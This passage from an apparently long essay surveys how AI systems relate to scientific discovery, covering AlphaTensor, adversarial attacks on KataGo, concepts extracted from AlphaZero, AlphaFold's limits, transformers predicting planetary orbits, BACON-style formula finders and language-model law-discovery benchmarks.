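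These results were new and guaranteed to be correct. But matrix multiplication met all three conditions for the method only because people had done a good deal of work first. Mathematicians had long known that an algorithm of this kind corresponds to a way of breaking up the block. According to DeepMind (2022), the team also designed a new network with knowledge of the problem built in, generated artificial training examples and exploited the problem's symmetries. AlphaTensor then solved a problem that people had already posed, without explaining why 47 multiplications suffice or proving that 46 would not. Proving that no faster method exists is a different task, and OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of that kind, for very large matrices, in November 2026.

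### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a publicly available Go program that learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. Go players surround territory with stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo.

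The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo a little, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

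One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

Most people would also have weaknesses if an opponent could practise against a frozen copy of them for months. But a novice can learn to avoid this trap from a short explanation, while KataGo proved very hard to teach. Its developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker stopped winning. After some further training, the attacker was able to win 47 percent of its games.

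In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried harder to fix the problem. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender, beat the retrained KataGo in 81 percent of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. They also tried a quite different type of neural network, and attackers using rings still beat it. The strongest version of KataGo they tested, from May 2024, had trained on many more ring positions, but it lost 56 percent of its games to another new attacker even when it ran 65,536 simulations a move.

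Most of the successful attacks used rings of slightly different shapes. People find these about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo's defence against one shape did not work well against others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes.

The rule that decides whether a group lives is the same for a ring as for any other shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches this rule in almost every position that arises between strong players but fails in others. William Farr's cholera formula had a similar fault. Superhuman play evidently doesn't require a general understanding of even the most basic facts about the game. It is less clear whether chess programs have comparable weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually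 vulnerable.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero nevertheless contains a great deal of chess knowledge, some of which people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to people.

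They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a simple direction along which the chosen line always scored higher. They kept only the candidates that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

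Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results got better on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

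This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. "Correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero, and they may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped settle this. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

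Professional Go players also seem to have learned from programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and brought human play closer to that of the engines. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause.

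It is hard to say who, if anyone, produced a theory in the chess study. AlphaZero supplied moves that the best players in the world had missed, but it made no claims about them, and the method for extracting its concepts doesn't describe them in words. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, and warn that these may not capture the full depth of the ideas. Grandmasters can't put all their knowledge into words either, but their feel for a position isn't a theory until somebody states it in a form that others can test.

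One of the puzzles has an explanation of this kind. AlphaZero attacks a knight with a bishop, Black advances a pawn to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have reached directly, so the detour looks pointless. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and has the better position, because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If that pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. Anyone can test this small causal explanation by moving the pawn back and having a chess engine evaluate the position. AlphaZero found the surprising move and a chess engine can check the explanation, but people proposed the explanation.

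## AlphaFold and a model of planetary orbits: accurate prediction without a theory

DeepMind's best-known scientific result came from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has little in common with AlphaZero beyond the use of a neural network. Its training started from shapes that biologists had already measured in the laboratory, rather than from self-play. DeepMind carried over the general technique of training large networks from its work on games, but not a game-playing algorithm.

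### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to work in a cell. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes CASP, the contest that measures progress on this problem. Every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

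Simulating the folding from the forces between the atoms takes too much computation. *Starting at Go* describes the statistical shortcuts that researchers turned to around 2010. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go together with a mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain touch.

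AlphaFold 2 builds on this idea. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where available, the measured shapes of a few relatives. The network predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens and gives a confidence score for each amino acid. Its designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. They first trained a network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. They then trained the final version on a mixture of examples, a quarter from that archive and three quarters from the first network's more confident predictions for other proteins.

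At CASP in 2020, half of AlphaFold 2's predictions placed the protein's backbone within an average of 0.96 ångströms of its measured position. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The next best team's figure was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2's predictions have been very useful to biologists. Measuring one protein structure can take months or years, while AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a medium-sized protein in about a minute. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that only 35 percent of human proteins had any measured structure, often of just a fragment. The predictions also help in the search for drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers looked for molecules that bind to a protein and did about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with measured ones.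 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold 2 doesn't explain how a protein reaches its shape, how long that takes or why the chain prefers that shape. The steps of its calculation don't show how a real protein folds either. The network starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves each one separately, often breaking the chain on the way, which a real protein can't do. Its accuracy also falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, although a real chain folds the same way however many relatives it has. Jumper and his co-authors describe the training goal as predicting the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is different from simulating a molecule.

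### Changing the protein so that the answer should change

A program could still have learned some physics during training. One test is to alter a protein so that physics clearly requires a different answer, while the protein still looks much like those in the training data.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. One of their proteins binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 amino acids that hold the ATP in its pocket, in three ways:

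- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

After the first change, all four programs still put the ATP in its usual place. After the other two, they mostly kept it in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The researchers then made the same kinds of changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Whichever change they made, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same arrangement for more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

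The first change, to glycine, is a weaker test of the programs than the other two. In physical simulations by Masters and colleagues, the ATP stayed bound 61 percent of the time in the normal protein and 42 percent of the time after the glycine change, so leaving it in place was defensible. After the other two changes it never stayed bound, so the programs were clearly wrong to leave it there.

The likely cause is that the programs received almost the same alignment and the same known shapes as before, because changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives a database search finds. This can't be the only cause, because the researchers also left the protein unchanged and replaced the ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and one other program moved the most highly charged version partly out of the pocket, but the other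 two hardly moved it.

Smaller changes also cause errors. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 and a newer program, Boltz-2, predict the deformation caused by a single mutation. Both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that deform a protein most.

The latest evidence is more mixed. Real proteins move between shapes, and *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) estimates how often Boltz-2 would produce the rarer ones. In experiments, chignolin, an artificial protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45 percent of the time. Boltz-2 leaves the folded shape only 0.0025 percent of the time, about 18,000 times too rarely. But in an enzyme called Src, the parts that moved most in Boltz-2's predictions were the ones that move when the real enzyme switches on, and they moved in the right direction.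 In another enzyme, Boltz-2 put a molecule in the main pocket when no other molecule was present, and in a second pocket when a competing molecule took the first. That matches experiments, although the training data contained both arrangements. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned physics and memorised examples. This seems right, though the evidence that it learned physics is weakest where the training data contained the answer.

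### A transformer that predicts orbits

Nobody knows whether protein folding has a simple law, so there is nothing to compare AlphaFold's inner workings with. Planetary orbits do have one. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

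F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would discover Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement would also account for more than 99 percent. But the transformer's average squared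 error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting no movement, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

The researchers reasoned that a network which had learned Newton's mechanics would use it when learning a related task from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, everything that happens next depends on the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small tasks, each to predict a different simple function of the state. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each task, which means they trained it a little further on new data. Copies that used Newton's mechanics should have made similar predictions for nearly identical states, but they often made different ones, and they often made similar predictions for very different states.

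The next task was force itself. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a formula-finding program to look for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples:

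| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance. The second hardly varies, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true state and the same examples of forces, and the formula-finding program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples. The examples were therefore good enough, at least for a method that already had the right variables, which the transformer had to work out from positions.

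Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is a little misleading, because by their description one fine-tuned network made the predictions for all five samples. A simpler reading is that the network's predictions follow no short formula, so the program fitted different noise each time. On either reading, the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

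The researchers tried an easier setting, with only two bodies of similar mass, and got another wrong law, m₁/eʳ. They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. The other values were easy to calculate because the sun was at the centre. Multiplying a known value by its squared distance gives a constant, and dividing that constant by any other squared distance gives the missing value. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text certainly included Newton's law. This was a small test, and much stronger models have replaced all three.

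A second experiment in the same study suggests why a network can predict well with so little understanding. Networks trained on Othello almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had been trained to predict the next move and had learned just enough about the board to do so.

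### Was the test fair?

The main objection is that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that matched the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the predictions of a fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the match came from the transformer's processing. A formula fitted to the first sum included a 1/r² term, as Newton's law requires, plus a term that is not in the law.

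They also found that the fine-tuning weakened the network's record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact, apparently because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass and the network could rely on shortcuts. This explains the failure in our own solar system well, but it is a weaker explanation for the five strange formulas, which came from systems whose stars had different masses.

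The result of Internò and colleagues strongly suggests that the transformer learned something about force. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour, which is why Vafa and colleagues chose to test behaviour. Finding the right sum also required people who already knew Newton's law to supply the true forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* whether different training would help. They traced part of the problem to how the original experiment represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like unrelated words, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. The network never learned this well, so it couldn't compute distances. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

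This produced a better predictor, but one that resembled Kepler. When the network could see 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. The researchers then let it see just the last two positions, and it encoded the force almost perfectly. The reason is a standard approximation for short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

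A network given two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

This shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but the researchers supplied much of what Newton had to discover. They chose two positions because they knew that his equations require two. Gravity also had the same strength in all their simulated systems. If the stars had differed in mass, two positions would not have been enough, because the strength of a star's pull can't be calculated from them. The network also didn't produce an equation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they had to know what to look for to find the force inside it.

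The network that was given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces. Someone who trained both and kept the more accurate one would have discarded the Newtonian model in favor of the Keplerian one. Training for accuracy alone can therefore lead away from an explanation, at least when all the test cases resemble the training data.

### From formulas to unexplained prediction

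Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, see this as part of a wider trend. Human physics, in their account, went from predicting patterns, as ancient astronomers did with eclipses, to laws such as Kepler's, and then to theories based on general principles, such as relativity. The prominent contributions of AI have gone the other way. Early programs searched for explicit formulas, while recent successes such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast predict very well and give little or no explanation. They sort discoveries into three categories:

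| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | The transistor | Protein structure prediction |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, general relativity | None |

They think category C is empty because of how such discoveries are made. Einstein arrived at general relativity by starting from principles, proposing a theory that satisfied them and then looking for ways to test it, rather than by fitting the theory to data. This is a form of abduction, or inferring a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. In their view, new ideas are easy to come up with, and the scarce skill is judging which ones deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so AI systems have little to learn it from.

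The historical claim is the weaker part of the argument because it rests on chosen examples of "visible" work, with no count of what AI has contributed to physics over the years. Some explicit results are also newer than AlphaFold 2. AlphaTensor's multiplication methods came two years later, and Shalyt and colleagues list formulas that language models found in particle physics. They acknowledge that the trend is approximate and reflects what people choose to build. The choice of problem may explain much of the trend. A planet's orbit depends on a handful of quantities and a protein's shape on thousands of atoms, so a program that looks for short formulas was unlikely to succeed with proteins.

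No AI system has yet produced a new framework in physics, but this is weak evidence about what AI can do. Physicists produce one only a few times in a century, and capable AI systems have existed for a few years, so we wouldn't expect one yet even if the systems were as good at this as physicists are. The orbit experiments are better evidence, because there the law exists, the data are plentiful, and a network trained to predict still doesn't produce the law unaided.

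Shalyt's team also raise the possibility that people may not need to understand AI's discoveries, which would undercut the team's own case. AI systems might develop mathematics that they can pass on to one another but can't explain to us, and insisting on explanations would then only slow them down. The hard part would be recognising such a discovery, and the team suggest measuring how much it simplifies the description of the data.

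A theory that no human understands could still be a theory if it helped people or machines answer new questions, as Newton's law helps answer questions that Kepler never asked. The orbit experiment tested something close to this, and the transformer failed. The protein programs do somewhat better. Boltz-2 got a few things right beyond a protein's single most likely shape, but the programs fail badly on others, such as how often a small protein unfolds.

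Protein folding may also have no simple theory to find. Physics has often succeeded by treating one scale at a time, so that an astronomer can ignore the atoms inside a planet. In chemistry and biology the scales are often harder to separate, and Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can do there. In that case, AlphaFold's lack of an explanation for how proteins fold would be due as much to the nature of proteins as to the limits of AI.

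## BACON and its successors: programs that find formulas in data

AlphaFold and the orbit transformer make predictions without stating a law, but researchers have also built programs designed to state laws. The best-known early ones came from the group around Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would become chess champion. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that scientists use the same general processes as chess players choosing a move, doctors making a diagnosis or architects designing a house. If he was right, we don't need a separate theory to explain scientific discovery.

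### Discovery as guided search

Simon thought the main process in scientific discovery was search guided by rules of thumb. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) distinguishes strong methods, which exploit detailed knowledge of one field, from weak methods, which need little knowledge and therefore work in almost any field. An expert facing a familiar problem recognises the situation and calculates the answer, while a beginner tries things and backtracks. Scientists working on new problems have to work like beginners, because nobody yet has the knowledge that a strong method would need.

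Simon and his co-authors accept that science involves many activities, such as designing experiments, finding patterns and testing theories. They claim that each breaks down into smaller problems, none of which requires a special kind of thought. This is the best theoretical reason to expect progress at chess to accompany progress in science, but it applies only to programs that use weak methods. Deep Blue relied heavily on strong methods, such as chess-specific circuits and evaluation terms, so even on Simon's view its victory was little evidence about science.

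### How BACON found Kepler's third law

The group's main evidence was a series of programs called BACON, after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted science to build its laws up from observations. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of them that stays constant. Its central rules are:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
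- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.

BACON treats each ratio or product as a new column and applies the same rules to it. Simon and colleagues show this with Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Here are three of their six planets, with D in multiples of the earth's distance and P converted from days to years:

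| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 1.882 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.001 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 11.883 | 0.438 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet apart from small differences that BACON treats as noise.

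When there are more than two quantities, BACON varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. For a gas at a fixed temperature, it finds that pressure times volume is constant. It then repeats this at other temperatures, treats the constants as new data, and finds that they rise in proportion to temperature. BACON used the same few rules to recover Ohm's law of electric current and several laws of chemistry.

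BACON can also introduce a quantity that nobody measured. Two blocks joined by a stretched spring accelerate towards each other when released, and for any given pair the ratio of the accelerations is always the same. In one run, block A accelerated 1.2 times as much as block B and 0.8 times as much as block C. BACON assigned the number 1.2 to B and 0.8 to C. When it paired B with C, B accelerated 0.667 times as much as C, which is 0.8/1.2. One number for each block, which physicists call its mass, is therefore enough to predict the ratio for every pair. With ten blocks, ten numbers replace 45 ratios.

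### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler's third law says that D³/P² is constant but not why. Newton's law of gravity supplies the reason, which is easiest to see for a circular orbit. A planet of mass m needs a force of 4π²mD/P² to keep it on its circle, and the gravity of the sun, with mass M, provides GMm/D². Setting the two equal gives:

D³/P² = GM/4π²

The planet's mass cancels, so the same constant applies to all the planets. The constant depends on the mass of the body at the centre, so it should be different for the moon, which orbits the earth. It is about 330,000 times smaller, because the earth is about that much lighter than the sun. BACON could have found the moon's constant from a table of the earth's satellites, but it could not have connected it to the planets' constant.

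Newton's theory also corrects Kepler's law. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the exact version contains the sum of the sun's and the planet's masses, so Kepler's law is only approximately true. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, which raises Jupiter's constant by about 0.1 percent. A program looking for constants would treat a difference that small as noise.

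Simon and colleagues think the difference between describing and explaining is a matter of degree. They suggest that a law seems explanatory when it introduces a property, such as mass, that nobody can calculate directly from the measurements, and by that standard some of BACON's laws are explanations. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, replies that BACON identifies such a property only by the effect it was introduced to account for, which is like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This criticism is a little harsh, because the number BACON gave block B also predicts how B behaves with blocks it has not yet been tested with. But the program has no account of what mass is and does not link it to falling or to orbits.

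Simon himself had once gone from a formula to an explanation. In many books, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. In 1954 he found that 1/(i × (i + 1)) gives these fractions, where i is the number of occurrences, and then looked for a mechanism that would produce them. He proposed that the more often a writer has used a word, the more likely the writer is to use it again. A mental picture helped him, of water flowing down through a series of pools, each staying level because it fills as fast as it drains. Simon thought a BACON-like process had produced the formula, but he admitted that his theory of discovery did not account for the picture.

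### What people did before BACON started

The psychologist Csikszentmihalyi argued in *Motivation and Creativity* (1988) that such programs start from unrealistic conditions, because people have already chosen the variables, cleaned the data and decided what to ask.

Much depends on the choice of variables in the Kepler example. Once someone has supplied columns for D and P, a program with no rules of thumb could try all 48 combinations of the two with whole-number powers from −3 to 3. But astronomers can't directly observe how far Mars is from the sun. To calculate D from the positions of planets in the sky, they have to assume that the planets go round the sun, so the D column already depends on Copernicus's theory.

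The data could also be too convenient. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three imaginary planets, with D equal to 1, 4 and 9 and P equal to 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer notes that another formula fits them just as exactly:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

This complaint is fair for the first version but weaker for the later run with six planets. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit any three points, but the one that fits the first version's three points gives Mercury a year of slightly less than zero.

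Heeffer's other example, the bending of light as it enters water, is a stronger objection. Under the modern law, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the refracted angle is constant. BACON found this from a table of sines that its programmers had prepared. For many centuries, however, the authoritative figures were those of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. For incoming angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, he gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before, and the pattern continues to the end of the table. Heeffer thinks Ptolemy adjusted his measurements with a method that astronomers commonly used to construct tables. A program with the right curve-fitting rule would have found a formula that fit these figures perfectly, but the formula would have described the adjustment rather than the law of refraction.

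Heeffer also argues that Kepler did not work like BACON. Kepler believed that God had arranged the planets by geometry and musical harmony, so he proposed proportions and checked them against observations. He found the law in 1618, 17 years after he obtained the data he needed. But nobody knows exactly how he got the idea, so Heeffer is too confident in ruling out a search through the data. Even if Heeffer is right, a machine can find laws without working like Kepler, just as Deep Blue won without playing like Kasparov.

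### Simon's reply

*Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) deals mainly with the path from data to laws, and Simon's group did not claim that BACON covered all of science. The paper argues that important discoveries have been made by finding laws in data. Kepler's law preceded Newton's theory by decades. In the 1880s the schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off and correctly predicted further colours. Niels Bohr explained the formula about 30 years later.

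Simon and colleagues responded to the charge that programmers had slipped in the answers by saying that nobody has a formal test for this. A critic can only inspect the rules for signs of it, and BACON's rules are few and don't mention planets or gases. That is a reasonable defence of the rules, but it doesn't address whether the tables of data given to BACON contained hints.

Simon also had some evidence about people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 people received the planetary figures without being told what the numbers described, and four of them found Kepler's law in a laboratory session. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon counts this as a sign that great discoveries use ordinary thinking. The result does show that finding the law in the figures takes no genius, but this also means that step was probably not the hard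 part of Kepler's work.

Simon thought scientific questions come from surprise. A scientist working on one problem notices something unexpected and tries to explain it. As a student in 1935, Simon studied how Milwaukee divided its playground budget and saw that nobody was weighing the options as his economics course said they would. He spent the next 52 years investigating how people decide when they can't calculate the best choice. He and a colleague wrote a program, KEKADA, that responds to surprising results in a similar way. But Simon also held that there are "no expectations without knowledge", and BACON had no knowledge for a result to contradict.

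Another program of the period, Douglas Lenat's AM, did choose its own topics, but it used rules Lenat had written to judge which were interesting. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for finding and rating new ones, and its only goal was to pursue what it rated as interesting. It arrived at the whole numbers, multiplication and the primes, and conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had in 1742.

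Simon and colleagues admitted that neither BACON nor AM had discovered anything new to science. Alai adds that BACON never found a theory, even an old one. Later programs have found new laws, such as the formula for the concentration of dark matter that Shalyt's team list among AI's contributions to physics, but they have made much less progress in finding theories.

### From pendulums to rocket videos

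Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University presented in 2009, replaced BACON's rules with a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with random formulas, keeps the ones that fit the data best, and alters and combines them to make the next generation. Schmidt and Lipson tested the method on recordings of real moving objects, including pendulums, but they still chose what to record.

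In 2020 the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu published a program called AI Feynman. They tested it on data generated from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and it recovered all of them. The program uses a neural network to look for ways to simplify a problem or split it into parts. For example, the gravity between two stars depends on their positions only through the distance between them, so if the program detects this, it can replace six coordinates with one number.

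AI Feynman still received the right variables. Tegmark's group then gave a system a video of rockets flying in front of palm trees and had it predict each frame from the one before. In a Deccan Herald article, Tegmark said the system worked out the essential equations of motion. This partly answers the objection about variables, because the system had to extract the relevant quantities from the pictures. Tegmark acknowledged that such programs could not yet come up with the deep principles behind the formulas, such as relativity. His colleague Jesse Thaler thought AI had done so well at games because games have "a very well-defined notion of success", and that defining success for physical laws would itself be a breakthrough.

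In a study from New York University Abu Dhabi, Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo applied fairly simple AI techniques to experimental data on particles discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. The system found organising principles behind dozens of particles without the mathematics physicists used at the time, according to a news agency report, WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026).

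This is better evidence than BACON's tidy tables, since the data came from real experiments. But physicists had decided which properties of the particles to measure, and the researchers knew the data contained a pattern. Physicists had first sorted the particles into families, and in 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig explained the families by proposing that the particles consist of smaller ones, now called quarks. Finding the families is closer to Kepler's description of the planets' orbits than to Newton's explanation of them.

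### Testing language models

Language models bring a new difficulty because their training data includes textbooks. A model that produces Kepler's law from a table may be reproducing the law from its training data instead of finding it in the table. This overlap between test answers and training data is called contamination.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent models from relying on memorized equations. In 111 of its 239 problems, a familiar equation is rearranged to give a different quantity, much as Kepler's law could be rearranged to give a planet's distance from its period. The equations in the other 128 combine known scientific terms with invented ones. The best system tested found the correct form of the equation in 31.5 percent of cases.

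*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 known laws of physics, for instance by changing a square to a cube, to make 108 laws that don't hold in the real world. A model can't look up data for these laws, so it has to choose values such as a mass or a distance, run a simulated experiment and decide what to try next. In the harder tasks, the altered law is one part of a larger system, and the model receives the equations for the other parts.

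OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9 percent of all tasks. It scored 90.3 percent on the easiest kind and 40.3 percent on the hardest. GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, scored 5.8 percent overall. These models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are better evidence of rapid progress than of a limit. Small amounts of noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Access to a tool for running code helped the weaker models but hurt some of the stronger ones, which tended to stop exploring and refine a formula that was only good enough.

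These results answer much of the complaint about ready-made data, because the models gathered their own. The complaint about variables still applies because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, *NewtonBench* specifies which quantities matter. *NewtonBench* also sets the question and guarantees that a compact law exists.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (late 2026) tested whether models could find laws that fit scientific data and are consistent with what is known about the subject. The models struggled to do both, and often failed to pick the best law from the candidates they had produced. This fits the view of Shalyt and colleagues that judging ideas is harder than having them. It also poses a difficulty for Simon's thesis, since a search is only as good as its method of scoring candidates.

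*EurekaBench* (2026) has agents (language models that can carry out a series of actions) propose mechanisms for phenomena such as the flow of ice shelves. It scores how well each mechanism predicts and, separately, whether it yields insights that could guide further research. The strongest agents came close to human scientists on prediction but scored far lower on insight, partly because they focused too much on predictive accuracy.

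## Language models at chess: broad ability with uneven skills

Deep Blue and AlphaZero were superb at chess but could do almost nothing else. Language models have much broader abilities but are weaker at chess. By 2026 the best of them could write software and prove theorems. Nobody had built them for chess, but if general ability brought mastery of chess with it, they should play very well.

### Four years of chess results

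Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings gives the score the stronger one should expect, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

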